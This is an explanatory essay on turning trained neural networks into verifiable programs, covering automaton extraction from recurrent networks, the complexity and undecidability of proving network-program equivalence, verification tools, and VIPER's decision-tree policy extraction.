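# Distilling neural network mechanisms into verifiable programs

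## What it means to turn a network into a program and verify it

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an optimisation procedure runs the network on examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the gap. The result is a function that performs a task, often very well, but comes with no description of how it does so. For ordinary software, the source code is such a description. Since the 1980s, researchers in formal methods have produced mathematical proofs that particular pieces of hardware and software behave as intended.

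One line of AI safety research tries to recover the algorithm that a trained network's weights carry out, write it as explicit code (the extracted program), and prove properties of that code. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, proposed also running verified code in place of the network. But the network and the extracted program are different objects, and a theorem about one is easily mistaken for a theorem about the other.

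### Inside a network

The simplest networks pass a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by weights, adds constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. A stack of such layers is called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. The numbers between input and output are the network's activations.

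A recurrent network handles sequences by repeating one step. At step *t* it combines the current input xₜ with a list of numbers carried over from the step before, the hidden state, and computes

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ),  yₜ = g(hₜ)

where f and g are themselves small networks and yₜ is the output. The hidden state is the network's only memory. Whatever it needs from the first item of a sequence when it reaches the hundredth has to survive in h through ninety-nine applications of f.

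Transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, have no such bottleneck. A transformer turns every item of its input (a word fragment, say, or a number) into a vector and adds a second vector that marks the item's position. From then on each position has a running total, the residual stream, to which every later layer adds its own output. There are two sorts of layer. MLP layers work on each position separately. Attention layers move information between positions: the network scores each position against the ones before it, converts the scores into shares that sum to one (the softmax function does this), and adds to the running total a mixture of what stands at those positions, in proportion to the shares. For a network with a single attention layer and no MLP, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*,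 write the whole step as

h⁽¹⁾ = softmax(h⁽⁰⁾QKᵀh⁽⁰⁾ᵀ / √d) · h⁽⁰⁾VO + h⁽⁰⁾

Here h⁽⁰⁾ is the residual stream before the layer, h⁽¹⁾ is the stream after it, and d is the length of the vectors. The weight matrices Q and K determine which positions the layer attends to, and V and O determine what it copies from them. A last matrix turns the final position's vector into one score for each possible answer, and the network outputs the answer with the highest score.

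Mechanistic interpretability studies a network's weights and activations to find the algorithm they carry out. For example, Gross and colleagues trained small transformers to output the largest of four numbers, and found that the networks attend much more strongly to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, define an interpretation as a human-readable program that operates on features of the input instead of raw activations. Much interpretability work produces only a diagram or a paragraph of explanation, which is not enough for verification because a proof checker needs code.

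### Specifications and proof checkers

A specification is a formal statement of what the output must satisfy for every allowed input. For a sorting program, it might require the output list to be in ascending order and to contain exactly the items of the input list. Without the second requirement, a program that always returns an empty list would provably meet the specification.

Specifications can also apply to a network directly. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) describe the standard problem, which takes a network, a condition on inputs and a condition that marks outputs as unsafe, and asks whether any input that meets the first condition produces an output that meets the second. For networks built from ReLUs, with conditions of a similarly simple form, a solver can answer this exactly. But the problem is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast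 in every case as networks grow, and verifiers often work with approximate bounds on the output.

Tools for verifying code are older and easier to use than tools for verifying networks. In the programming language Dafny, the user writes the code along with assumptions about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. An automated prover then tries to show that the guarantees hold for every input that fits the assumptions. In harder cases the user has to help, for example by stating what remains true on each pass through a loop. Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant. The user or another program supplies the proof, and a small trusted core checks it.

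A proof can be very hard to find, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length, but it is easy to check. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for the Metamath proof language that is written in 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. So we can trust a proof from any source, even an untrusted AI system, as long as the checker is sound and the theorem is the one somebody wanted proved.

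### One adder and two theorems

A recurrent network can be trained to add two binary numbers of ten digits each. At each step, it reads one pair of digits, starting from the right, and outputs one digit of the sum. Schoolbook addition requires remembering only the carry between steps. To add 11 (three) and 01 (one), the first step adds 1 and 1, writes 0 and carries 1. The second step adds 1, 0 and the carry, and again writes 0 and carries 1. The third step has only the carry left and writes 1, which gives 100, or four.

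Suppose someone extracts a program from the network, as *Opening the AI Black Box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) did for a network of this kind. On each pass through its loop, the program reads three bits: the two digits and the carry. It writes 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and sets the new carry to 1 if at least two are.

The first theorem one might want is a specification proof that this program adds, meaning that for every pair of ten-digit strings, it outputs the last ten digits of their sum. At the beginning, no digits have been written and the carry is 0, so both are right. If the digits written so far and the carry are right at the start of a pass, they are still right at the end, which can be shown by checking all eight combinations of the three bits involved. They are therefore right after ten passes. Checking eight cases proves the result for all 1,048,576 pairs, and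 the same argument works for numbers of a thousand digits.

The second theorem is that the program and the network give the same output on every pair. The eight cases don't help here, because the network has no variable called "carry". Its hidden state is made of real numbers, and at best the states that stand for "carry 1" lie close together in one region and those that stand for "carry 0" lie in another. An equivalence proof has to show that each step takes any state in the correct region to another state in the correct region, and that small deviations don't accumulate until an output digit flips. For numbers with ten binary digits, one can instead run both on all 1,048,576 pairs and compare the outputs. The number of pairs grows to about 1.1 trillion at twenty digits and about 3.4 × 10^38 at sixty-four.

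Either theorem can hold without the other. The specification proof would be the same if a programmer who had never seen the network had copied the adder from a textbook. It contains none of the network's weights, so by itself it can't establish anything about the network. Conversely, if the network gets even one pair wrong, a program that matches it everywhere gets that pair wrong too, and no sound checker would accept a proof that the program adds. When both theorems hold, the network itself adds correctly on all the inputs that the equivalence proof covers.

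### Which of the two is running

Whether the missing equivalence proof matters depends on what gets deployed.

If the program runs in the network's place, the specification proof is enough for safety, in so far as the specification captures what safety requires. Say the program and the network disagree on one input in a hundred. On those inputs users now get the program's answer, and the program's answer provably meets the specification. What may have gone missing is skill. A specification for a driving controller might forbid speeds above some limit near pedestrians, and a program that never moves the car satisfies it. Agreement with the network is then the measure of how much of the network's competence has survived the extraction, and people will want it to be high for the ordinary reason that they want a car that drives. (Adders are unusual here. The specification fixes every digit of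 the output, so a verified adder has all the skill there is to have, whether or not it resembles any network.)

If the network stays in use and the program serves as an explanation of it, proving that the program meets a specification does not verify the network. Carrying the result over requires a proof that the two are equivalent, or at least a proven bound on the error between them. For example, if the program provably never commands more than 48 km/h, and the network's command provably stays within 1 km/h of the program's on the same set of inputs, then the network never commands more than 49 km/h on that set. A bound on how often the two disagree, rather than by how much, gives a weaker guarantee. If they disagree on at most one percent of inputs, the network breaks the specification on at most one percent of inputs, but the bound doesn't identify which ones, and an adversary who chooses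 the inputs can look for them.

George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) point out in *TorchLean* that a trained network may exist as an object in a training framework, an exported file, code running on a graphics processor and the subject of a proof on paper, and that converting between these forms can change what gets computed. Most verification methods assume exact real numbers, but deployed networks round at every step. George and colleagues cite work by Jia and Rinard (2020), who used the resulting numerical error to refute robustness claims about networks. An equivalence theorem about the idealised network therefore needs a further argument to show that it holds for the deployed one.

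### Grades of evidence for agreement

Agreement can be defined more or less strictly. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (2022) distinguishes strict equality of outputs, equality within a tolerance ε, and equality of the top-scoring answer only. The paper compares pairs of networks, but its definitions and method also apply to a network and a program. One describes both as constraints, adds the constraint that their outputs differ, and gives all the constraints to a solver. If the solver proves that no input satisfies them all, the network and program agree. For a program that outputs digits and a network that outputs real numbers, it is sensible to define agreement as equality after rounding.

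Whichever notion one picks, the weakest evidence in common use is match accuracy, the share of randomly drawn inputs on which the two objects give identical answers. Palumbo and colleagues attach confidence intervals to this figure, which makes it possible to calculate how much disagreement a perfect score still allows. Suppose the adder and its network agree on 65,536 random pairs, the size of the test batch on which Michaud and colleagues checked the accuracy of their networks. At 95 percent confidence, the rate of disagreement is then below about 0.0046 percent, so the two could still differ on about 48 of the 1,048,576 possible pairs. The estimate holds only for inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs.

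Measured error on recorded inputs is a little better than sampling. The extractor publishes a fixed list of inputs and the size of the discrepancy on them, which is more informative than a count of hits and misses. Anyone can rerun the comparison and get the same number, but the result covers only the listed inputs. If they weren't chosen at random, it doesn't even support the statistical inference above, so its advantage over sampling is mostly accountability. And when inputs are continuous, as with images, Hadad and colleagues warn that two objects that match at any finite number of points can differ when those points change slightly.

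Unlike testing, a proven bound over a stated set covers every input in the set. Hadad and colleagues prove such bounds for circuits, which are parts of a network thought to account for some behaviour. They join the full network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then use a verifier to certify that the two outputs stay within a tolerance δ of each other for every point in small regions around chosen images. The guarantee doesn't cover inputs outside those regions. Gross and colleagues prove a related result for their transformers, an accuracy bound, which is a lower limit on how often the network itself is right. This bound doesn't involve an extracted program. But if a program provably gives the only right answer on every input, and the network is provably right on at least 95 percent of them, then the two provably agree on at least 95 percent.

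The strictest standard is that the program equals the network on all inputs. Palumbo and colleagues call this "much too strong in practice" as a requirement on interpretations, and settle for equality with high probability. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) shows that proving two ReLU networks equal within a tolerance is coNP-complete. A single input can refute such a claim and is quick to check, but every known procedure for proving the claim takes exponential time in the worst case. Testing every input works only for small finite sets. Gross and colleagues used sequences of four numbers between 0 and 63, about 16.8 million in all, because four was the longest length at which they could feasibly run the network on every sequence.

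Worst-case results don't rule out that particular networks are easy to verify, and a network whose algorithm somebody already understands may well be one of them. The practical questions are whether a program extracted from a trained network can be proved both to meet its specification and to agree with the network, over what inputs, and for networks of what size. Recurrent networks were a natural place to start because, if their hidden states gather into a few tight clusters, the program to look for is a table with one row per cluster.

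## Automata from recurrent networks, and when equivalence can be proven

A finite-state machine has finitely many states and a fixed table that gives the next state and the output for each current state and input symbol. For example, a machine with two states, "even" and "odd", can compute parity, which is whether the number of 1s read so far in a string of bits is odd. A 1 switches the state, a 0 leaves it unchanged, and the machine outputs 1 when the new state is "odd". In the 1990s, several groups trained recurrent networks on tasks that a small machine can solve, then tried to extract the machine from the networks' hidden states.

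### Clustering hidden states

Omlin and Giles's 1996 method divides the range of each hidden unit's values into q equal intervals, which splits the space of hidden states into boxes. Starting from the initial state's box, it feeds the network each possible symbol, records which box the next hidden state lands in, and repeats this from each new box. The boxes it reaches become the automaton's states, and the recorded moves become its transition table. Other researchers ran the network on many strings, collected the hidden states, and grouped them with k-means, which sorts points into k clusters.

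Two decades later, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav tried both approaches on larger networks in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017), and neither worked well. Omlin and Giles had used 8 hidden numbers, which makes 256 boxes at q = 2. The smallest networks in the 2017 paper had about 10^15 boxes. After 1,000 seconds the interval method had often produced more than 60,000 states, and its tables were still too incomplete to process most strings of length 1,000. The k-means method requires the user to choose k in advance and cannot detect and repair a partition that is too coarse.

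Clustering also has a problem in principle, because it merges hidden states that are close but not identical. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) extracts an automaton from a recurrent network trained on parity. It points out that if two input strings lead to exactly the same hidden state, their hidden states will remain identical whatever symbols are added to both, because the next hidden state depends only on the current one and the new symbol. States that are only close can drift apart over later steps until the network gives different outputs for them, and then no single row of the table is right for both.

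### Learning a machine from the network's answers

Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, learns an unknown finite-state machine by querying a teacher. The learner can ask whether the machine accepts a given string (a membership query) or whether a complete candidate machine is correct (an equivalence query). If the candidate is wrong, the teacher must return a counterexample, which is a string that the candidate misclassifies. Weiss and colleagues used a trained network as the teacher, so a membership query takes one run of the network.

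L* keeps a table whose rows are strings that lead to different states, along with each of those strings extended by one symbol, and whose columns are endings. Each entry records whether the network accepts the row's string followed by the column's ending. If two rows differ anywhere, their strings must lead to different states, because the same ending produces different answers.

Suppose the network has learned parity and accepts strings with an odd number of 1s. L* starts with the empty string as its only state and only ending. The network rejects the empty string, rejects 0 and accepts 1. The row for 1 matches no existing state, so 1 becomes the second state. Two more runs show that the network accepts 10 and rejects 11. Both rows match existing states, so every transition now has a destination. After five runs of the network, L* proposes the two-state parity machine. If a counterexample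 is found, L* adds one of the counterexample's endings as a new column, which separates strings that had looked alike and adds states to the candidate.

Equivalence queries are much harder. Weiss and colleagues judged an exact answer likely to be intractable and substituted a test. The test builds a second machine from the network by the older method, starting from a partition that puts all hidden states in one cell, and explores this machine and the L* candidate side by side. When the two classify a string differently, the test uses the network's own classification to determine which is wrong. If the candidate is wrong, the test returns the string to L* as a counterexample. If the partition is wrong, the test splits a cell containing hidden states that behave differently, using a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the points on either side.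 The first split is more aggressive, cutting along ten dimensions at once in the experiments, because a very coarse partition tends to agree with a candidate that is far too small. The test accepts once the two machines agree, and a time limit stops the extraction if they never do.

Every counterexample from this procedure is genuine, since the network has classified it. Accepting a candidate does not guarantee that it is equivalent to the network, as Weiss and colleagues note, because the candidate and the second machine can both be wrong in the same way.

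The easiest tasks were the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small languages over the symbols 0 and 1, such as all strings that don't contain 000. Weiss and colleagues trained a network of gated recurrent units (GRUs), which have learned switches that control how much of the hidden state to overwrite, on each grammar. Extraction recovered the right machine in under two seconds for all seven. They also generated 54 random machines, trained a GRU or an LSTM (long short-term memory, an older gated design) on each, and ran extraction with a limit of 30 seconds. In 36 of the 54 cases, the extracted machine recognized exactly the same language as the original. For GRUs trained on ten-state machines over three letters, the extracted machines matched the networks on at least 99.8 percent of sampled strings, even at length 1,000. But in one LSTM run the test accepted a two-state machine that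 fitted its network poorly, which can happen because the test doesn't guarantee equivalence.

A harder task was to recognise balanced parentheses with letters scattered among them. No finite-state machine can do this for every nesting depth, because it would need a separate state for each depth, so an extracted machine can be correct only up to some depth. Two networks, a GRU and an LSTM, classified all of their roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. Each counterexample added one level of nesting to what the L* candidate could handle, and within 400 seconds the candidates handled eight levels and agreed with their networks on 99.98 percent of the training strings. When Weiss and colleagues answered the equivalence queries by random sampling instead, the candidates reached levels two and three, with agreement of 87 and 94 percent. The partition test also found an unbalanced string that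 the GRU accepts.

Errors of this kind were common. One LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the extraction revealed that the network also accepts "25.net" and "5x.nem", neither of which contains an @. But the extraction failed to produce a usable automaton. Its last complete candidate had 134 states and was close to random on the training strings, and Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton describes the network's behaviour. The method can therefore find faults in a network even when it produces no usable program.

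Research on extraction has continued. For instance, *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) presents a method that handles very large and even infinite alphabets. It still uses networks trained on the Tomita grammars to compare this method with earlier ones.

### What a sampled equivalence test guarantees

Random sampling found fewer counterexamples than the partition test in those experiments, but it has the advantage that passing it supports a precise statistical statement. The PAC ("probably approximately correct") variant of L* builds on this idea, and *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) credits Mayr and Yovine with adapting it to neural networks.

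The guarantee takes a few lines to derive. Choose a distribution D over strings, a tolerable rate of disagreement ε and a tolerable risk δ. Draw m strings from D and run both the candidate and the network on each. If the two disagree on more than a share ε of D, a single draw misses the disagreement with probability below 1 − ε, and all m draws miss it with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). To push this below δ, it is enough to take m = ln(1/δ)/ε. Since L* may ask many equivalence queries, and each is another chance to pass a bad candidate by luck, the i-th test gets the smaller allowance δ/2^i. The allowances then add up to no more than δ, and the i-th test needs

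mᵢ = (ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2) / ε

strings. With ε at 0.1 percent and δ at 5 percent, that comes to 3,689 strings for the first query and 9,928 for the tenth. The size of the network doesn't enter into it, so the test is as cheap for a thousand hidden numbers as for eight, apart from the cost of running the network.

If the last candidate passes, with at least 95 percent confidence it disagrees with the network on at most 0.1 percent of strings drawn from D. As with match accuracy, the choice of D matters. If D picks symbols uniformly, for example, almost no long string has balanced parentheses, so a machine that rejects everything may well pass.

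### Exact equivalence in theory

How hard an equivalence proof is depends on the network's architecture, the precision of its arithmetic and whether its inputs have a maximum length.

Feed-forward ReLU networks, which have no memory and read an input of fixed size, are the easiest case. Once we fix which ReLUs are on and which are off (outputting zero), the network is linear, and a linear program can answer any question about linear conditions on its inputs and outputs. But n ReLUs have 2^n on-off patterns, and although solvers rule out most of them many at a time, verifying even a single network is NP-complete. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Revisiting Differential Verification* that deciding whether two such networks always give the same top-scoring answer is coNP-complete, like deciding whether their outputs are equal within a tolerance.

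Equivalence can be undecidable for recurrent networks when strings can be any length, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2017) proves this for pairs of recurrent networks. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) proves it for a recurrent network and a finite-state machine that assigns probabilities. The network in that proof has one recurrent layer of ReLUs, computes with exact fractions, and weights each string by multiplying its predictions for successive symbols.

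The proof relies on a construction by Siegelmann and colleagues in which a recurrent network simulates a Turing machine. A single hidden number can hold a stack of bits, written as a fraction in base 4, and a few arithmetic operations add a bit to the stack or remove one. Two stacks are enough to simulate any Turing machine. Marzouk and de la Higuera give the simulating network another hidden number that stays at 0 until the Turing machine halts and then becomes 1. As long as this number is 0, the network predicts "another letter a" and "end of string" with probability one half each. They compare this network with a one-state automaton that always makes those same predictions. The two are equivalent if and only if the Turing machine never halts, so a procedure for deciding equivalence would also solve the halting problem, which Turing proved undecidable.

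The extracted programs above give a yes or no instead of a probability. Marzouk and de la Higuera list as an open question whether an algorithm can decide if a finite-state machine accepts exactly the strings to which a network gives at least some threshold weight. Their own results seem to imply that none can for networks where the weights they give strings needn't form a probability distribution. They show that no algorithm can decide whether any string reaches the threshold, which is the same as deciding whether the network is equivalent to the machine that rejects everything. Bollig (2026) also states, in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, that it is undecidable whether a recurrent network accepts any string at all.

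The stack construction relies heavily on exact arithmetic. In base 4, each bit on a stack takes up two binary digits, so a 16-bit number can hold a stack of only eight bits. Other constructions can work with less precision. In *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, Alsmann and Lange (2025) studied state space models, newer relatives of recurrent networks whose hidden state changes by a linear rule at each step. They simulate a machine that uses two counters instead of stacks. After n steps, a counter holds at most n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write down. Satisfiability therefore remains undecidable when precision grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

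With a fixed number of bits per hidden number, a recurrent network over a finite alphabet has finitely many hidden states, so it is a finite-state machine and equivalence is decidable. According to *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020), comparing two deterministic machines takes time polynomial in their size. But a network with 100 hidden numbers of 16 bits each has up to 2^1600 states, so the comparison is impractical unless the network visits very few of them.

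| Question | Arithmetic | String length | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do two ReLU feed-forward networks always give the same top answer? (Teuber and colleagues) | exact | fixed input size | coNP-complete |
| Are a ReLU recurrent language model and a probabilistic automaton equivalent? (Marzouk and de la Higuera) | exact fractions | unlimited | undecidable |
| The same question | exact fractions | at most m, with m written in binary | EXP-hard (exponential time in the worst case) |
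| Does a state space model accept any string? (Alsmann and Lange) | precision grows with log of length | unlimited | undecidable |
| The same question | exact | at most n, with n written in unary | NP-complete |
| The same question, for models with a diagonal update matrix | constant number of bits | unlimited | PSPACE-complete |

(Writing m in binary means that a bound of thirty digits allows a billion steps, while in unary the bound is as long to write as the strings it allows. PSPACE-complete problems are solvable with a modest amount of memory, but every known method can take exponential time.)

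Marzouk and de la Higuera also show that when a network's weights do form a probability distribution, an algorithm can decide whether the network and the automaton give any string probabilities that differ by more than a chosen c. The algorithm lists strings until they carry at least 1 − c of the probability under both, after which the two probabilities of any remaining string can't differ by more than c. This guarantee is weak for language models because they give nearly every long string a tiny probability, and disagreements on those strings never count.

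### What current checkers handle

Despite these worst-case results, existing tools can prove equivalence for particular networks. Most compare two feed-forward networks, typically an original and a compressed copy. VeryDiff, built by Teuber and colleagues, passes a set of possible inputs through both networks layer by layer. It bounds the values in each network and also the difference between corresponding values. This difference starts at zero and stays small if the weights are similar, so the bounds on it are much tighter than those obtained by analysing the networks separately and subtracting.

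On networks for aircraft collision avoidance, VeryDiff proved equality within a tolerance in 150 cases, compared with 121 for α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier. On networks that classify handwritten digits, VeryDiff proved 352 cases and α,β-CROWN proved 175. The digit benchmark covers only small regions around chosen images. Teuber and colleagues consider it typically impossible to prove that a pruned network, which has had some weights deleted, gives the same top answer as the original on large parts of the input space, because pruning always changes some answers.

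They therefore proposed a weaker property, which requires the two networks to give the same top answer only where the original network's confidence is at least δ. For networks that classify particle jets at CERN, VeryDiff proved this over wide ranges of inputs in 77 cases and α,β-CROWN in 18. The guarantee's usefulness depends on how reliable the original network's confidence is. Two years later, *SimCert* (2026) reported that existing tools could compare a network with a copy that stores its weights at lower precision, but that most evaluation of pruned copies was still empirical.

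These methods transfer badly to extracted programs. VeryDiff's advantage depends on the two networks having similar weights, but a finite-state machine rewritten as a ReLU network will have weights unlike those of the trained network. A recurrent network also has to be unrolled into one copy per time step before a feed-forward tool can analyze it, and the proof does not extend beyond the chosen number of steps.

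### Parity, worked by hand

A proof that covers inputs of every length can still be very short. The two networks in this illustration are built by hand, not trained. Each network keeps a single hidden number h, which starts at 0. It reads one bit x per step and outputs 1 when h is above 0.5. Both networks compute |h − x| with two ReLUs, as ReLU(h − x) + ReLU(x − h). If h is exactly the parity of the earlier bits, 0 or 1, then |h − x| is exactly the parity once x is included.

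Network A replaces h with 0.98|h − x|. Let p be the true parity and e = |h − p| the error. Taking |h − x| doesn't change the error, because a 0 changes neither h nor p, and a 1 turns them into 1 − h and 1 − p. Multiplying by 0.98 then shrinks h. If the new parity is 0, the error shrinks to 0.98e. If it is 1, h drops from 1 − e to 0.98(1 − e), and the error grows to 0.02 + 0.98e. The worst case is a string whose parity is 1 at every step, so after t steps the error is at most 1 − 0.98^t.

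Since 0.98^34 is about 0.503, the error stays below 0.5 for 34 steps, and Network A is right on all of the roughly 34 billion strings up to that length. At length 35 it gets only one string wrong, a 1 followed by 34 zeros. On that string h ends at 0.98^35, about 0.493, so the network outputs 0 instead of 1. Every other string of length 35 has a parity of 0 at some step, which takes at least 0.01 off the final error and keeps it below 0.5.

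L* would propose the parity machine for Network A after the same five runs as before. A test that samples strings of length 35 uniformly would need about 100 billion draws for a 95 percent chance of finding the counterexample, and a test that samples only shorter strings would never find one.

Network B replaces h with s(|h − x|), where s(z) = ReLU(2z − 0.5) − ReLU(2z − 1.5). Up to z = 0.25 both ReLUs are off and s(z) = 0. From z = 0.75 upwards both are on, and s(z) = (2z − 0.5) − (2z − 1.5) = 1. In between, s rises in a straight line. Let the interval [0, 0.25] stand for "even" and [0.75, 1] for "odd". Four checks cover every combination of interval and bit:

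- From [0, 0.25] with x = 0, |h − x| lies in [0, 0.25], and the new h is 0, which is in "even".
- From [0, 0.25] with x = 1, |h − x| lies in [0.75, 1], and the new h is 1, which is in "odd".
- From [0.75, 1] with x = 0, |h − x| lies in [0.75, 1], and the new h is 1, which is in "odd".
- From [0.75, 1] with x = 1, |h − x| lies in [0, 0.25], and the new h is 0, which is in "even".

These are the four rows of the parity machine's table. The network starts at 0, inside the "even" interval, and each step takes it to the interval that matches the machine's next state. The threshold of 0.5 separates the intervals, so the outputs agree too. By induction, Network B gives the same output as the parity machine on strings of every length.

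In exact arithmetic h only takes the values 0 and 1, but using intervals lets the proof tolerate error. If rounding shifts h by up to 0.25 at every step, the same argument works with the intervals [−0.25, 0.25] and [0.75, 1.25], because s removes each error before the next can add to it. Network A has no such correction, and the same checks correctly fail on it. An input of 0 takes [0.75, 1] to [0.735, 0.98], which extends below 0.75. Lowering the bottom end doesn't help, because the network multiplies any positive lower end by 0.98 as well.

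### The general argument and its cost

The two intervals together form an invariant, a set of hidden states that the network provably never leaves once inside. The same argument works for any recurrent network with update f and any finite-state machine. We assign each machine state q a region R_q of hidden states and prove three things. First, the network's initial hidden state lies in the region of the machine's initial state. Second, for every state q and symbol a, f maps all of R_q into the region of the state that the machine moves to from q on reading a. Third, for every q, the network's output throughout R_q is the machine's output for q. Equivalence on inputs of every length follows by induction.

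The amount of computation doesn't depend on the length of the strings. There is one containment check for each pair of state and symbol, and each check covers a single step of the network, which is a feed-forward network. If the regions are boxes in a space of n hidden numbers, each check takes 2n solver queries, one for each face of a box. A machine with ten states and three symbols, checked against a network with 100 hidden numbers, therefore takes 6,000 queries. In the worst case, the time for each query is still exponential in the size of one step, but unrolling the network would multiply that size by the length of the string.

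Finding the regions is the difficult part. If the network and the machine agree on every string, suitable regions always exist, since we can let R_q be the set of all hidden states that the network reaches on strings that take the machine to q. But this set may have no finite description that a solver could use. Some ReLU networks with exact arithmetic agree with a machine on every string but have no suitable regions made of finitely many polytopes with rational corners. This follows from the undecidability results. Trying all strings in order eventually finds any disagreement. If every agreeing pair had regions of this form, trying all such regions in order would eventually find them, and running the two searches in parallel would decide equivalence, which is impossible for these networks.

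In *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020) automated the search for a related kind of invariant. One of their examples is a network with one memory cell that adds each input to its stored value and applies a ReLU. To show that the output can't reach 16 within five steps if all inputs lie between −3 and 3, they guess that the stored value before step t is at most 3(t − 1). This holds at the first step, when the value is 0, and if it holds before step t, then the value after that step is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t. One verification query on a feed-forward network checks this induction step for all t. The output at the fifth step is therefore at most 15. Their tool, RnnVerify, looks for upper and lower bounds of this form. It loosens a bound that it can't prove and tightens one that is too weak to imply the desired property.

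The test networks recognised speakers from voice samples and had about 220 neurons each, with two to eight memory cells in a recurrent layer. Jacoby and colleagues asked whether small changes to an input, of at most 0.01 per coordinate, could lift the second-ranked speaker above the first within 2 to 20 steps. In 1,919 of 2,850 cases, RnnVerify proved that they could not, and it left the others undecided. On a smaller network with 180 steps it took 2.5 seconds, while a tool based on unrolling had not finished after 24 hours.

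RnnVerify's bounds widen with every step, so it proves fewer properties over longer sequences, and each proof holds only up to a stated number of steps. An equivalence proof needs regions that stay fixed, as Network B's intervals do, and this requires a network that corrects its own small errors. RnnVerify also covers only plain ReLU recurrent networks. Jacoby and colleagues left to future work GRUs and LSTMs, the types of network from which Weiss and colleagues had extracted their machines. A verifier has to approximate smooth activation functions. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, tighten these approximations for tanh and sigmoid by splitting intervals at the most influential time steps. Their proofs concern small changes to individual inputs from image and pen-stroke benchmarks, and they still consider the accumulation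 of approximation errors over time the central difficulty.

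## Proposals to replace networks with verified code, and the objections

A program that replaces a network can be safe without a proof that it is equivalent to the network. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama extracted and verified such programs for small control tasks in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), five years before Tegmark and Omohundro proposed something similar for advanced AI.

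### A decision tree takes over from the network

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. It learns a policy, which is a function from the current state to an action. In the video game Pong, the state includes the positions of the ball and the paddle, and an action moves the paddle up, moves it down or leaves it still. Bastani and colleagues start with a neural network that already has a good policy and fit a decision tree to it. Each internal node compares one number in the state with a threshold to choose the left or right branch, and each leaf holds an action.

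Their algorithm, VIPER, alternates between playing and fitting:

1. The network plays several games, and VIPER records every state together with the network's action.
2. VIPER fits a tree to these pairs with CART, a standard tree-fitting algorithm.
3. The new tree plays several games. For every state it reaches, VIPER records the action that the network would have taken there, adds the new pairs to the old ones and fits another tree to all of them.
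4. After repeating step 3 a set number of times, VIPER keeps the tree that did best in cross-validation.

The tree has to play because a slightly wrong tree drifts into states that the network never visits, and recordings of the network's own games say little about those. This much comes from DAgger, an older imitation-learning algorithm. VIPER adds a weighting. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following the network from then on, and let V(s) be the same quantity when a is the network's own choice. Before fitting each tree, VIPER resamples the recorded pairs with probability proportional to

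V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

which is the cost of the worst possible action in s. A state where the ball is about to pass the paddle counts for a lot, and one where the ball is flying away counts for little.

Counting how often a tree's actions match the network's would be a poor way to judge it. Bastani and colleagues construct a task in which one policy agrees with the best policy in all but one of the states it visits but earns nothing, because that state is where it has to turn to reach the reward. Another policy disagrees almost everywhere and earns nearly the maximum. The weighting also produces smaller trees. On Atari Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while unweighted DAgger needed 7,967. Bastani and colleagues prove a bound on how much reward the weighted method can lose relative to the network, but the theorem assumes a convex loss, which decision trees don't have. The evidence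 that the trees retain the network's skill is therefore their score in test games.

They then proved properties of several trees:

| Task | Where the tree came from | What Bastani and colleagues proved about the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Toy Pong | a neural network | never loses, after a repair |
| Cart-pole (balancing a pole on a cart) while moving right | a neural network | the pole stays up for the first ten steps, under linearised physics |
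| Cart-pole, standing still | a classical controller | returns to upright from small deviations, under approximate physics |
| Atari Pong | a neural network | at five random states, small changes to the state don't change the action |

The toy Pong result is the strongest of these. A wall replaces the opponent, and the player loses if the paddle misses the ball at the bottom of the screen. The tree takes the same action in every state that leads to a given leaf, and the ball and paddle move linearly within that region of states. The game is therefore piecewise linear, so a solver can reason about it exactly. The invariant to prove was that a ball starting in the top half of the screen, with at least a minimum vertical speed, always gets back there within 40 steps.

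The tree had 31 nodes and a perfect score in test games, but the claim that it never loses turned out to be false. The solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillates and can miss the ball. The original network did not fail on this counterexample, though Bastani and colleagues note that they can't know whether it fails on others. They found two repairs, either adding a node at the top of the tree that picks a safer action in the bad region or making the paddle slightly longer. With either repair, the solver proved in under five seconds that the controller never loses. The proof does not cover the original network, but the tree plays the game in its place.

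The stability result is for a new tree that Bastani and colleagues fitted to a controller from classical control theory, which computes its actions from a model of the physics. They used this controller instead of the cart-pole neural network because neither the network nor its tree was stable, since the reward only required that the pole not fall.

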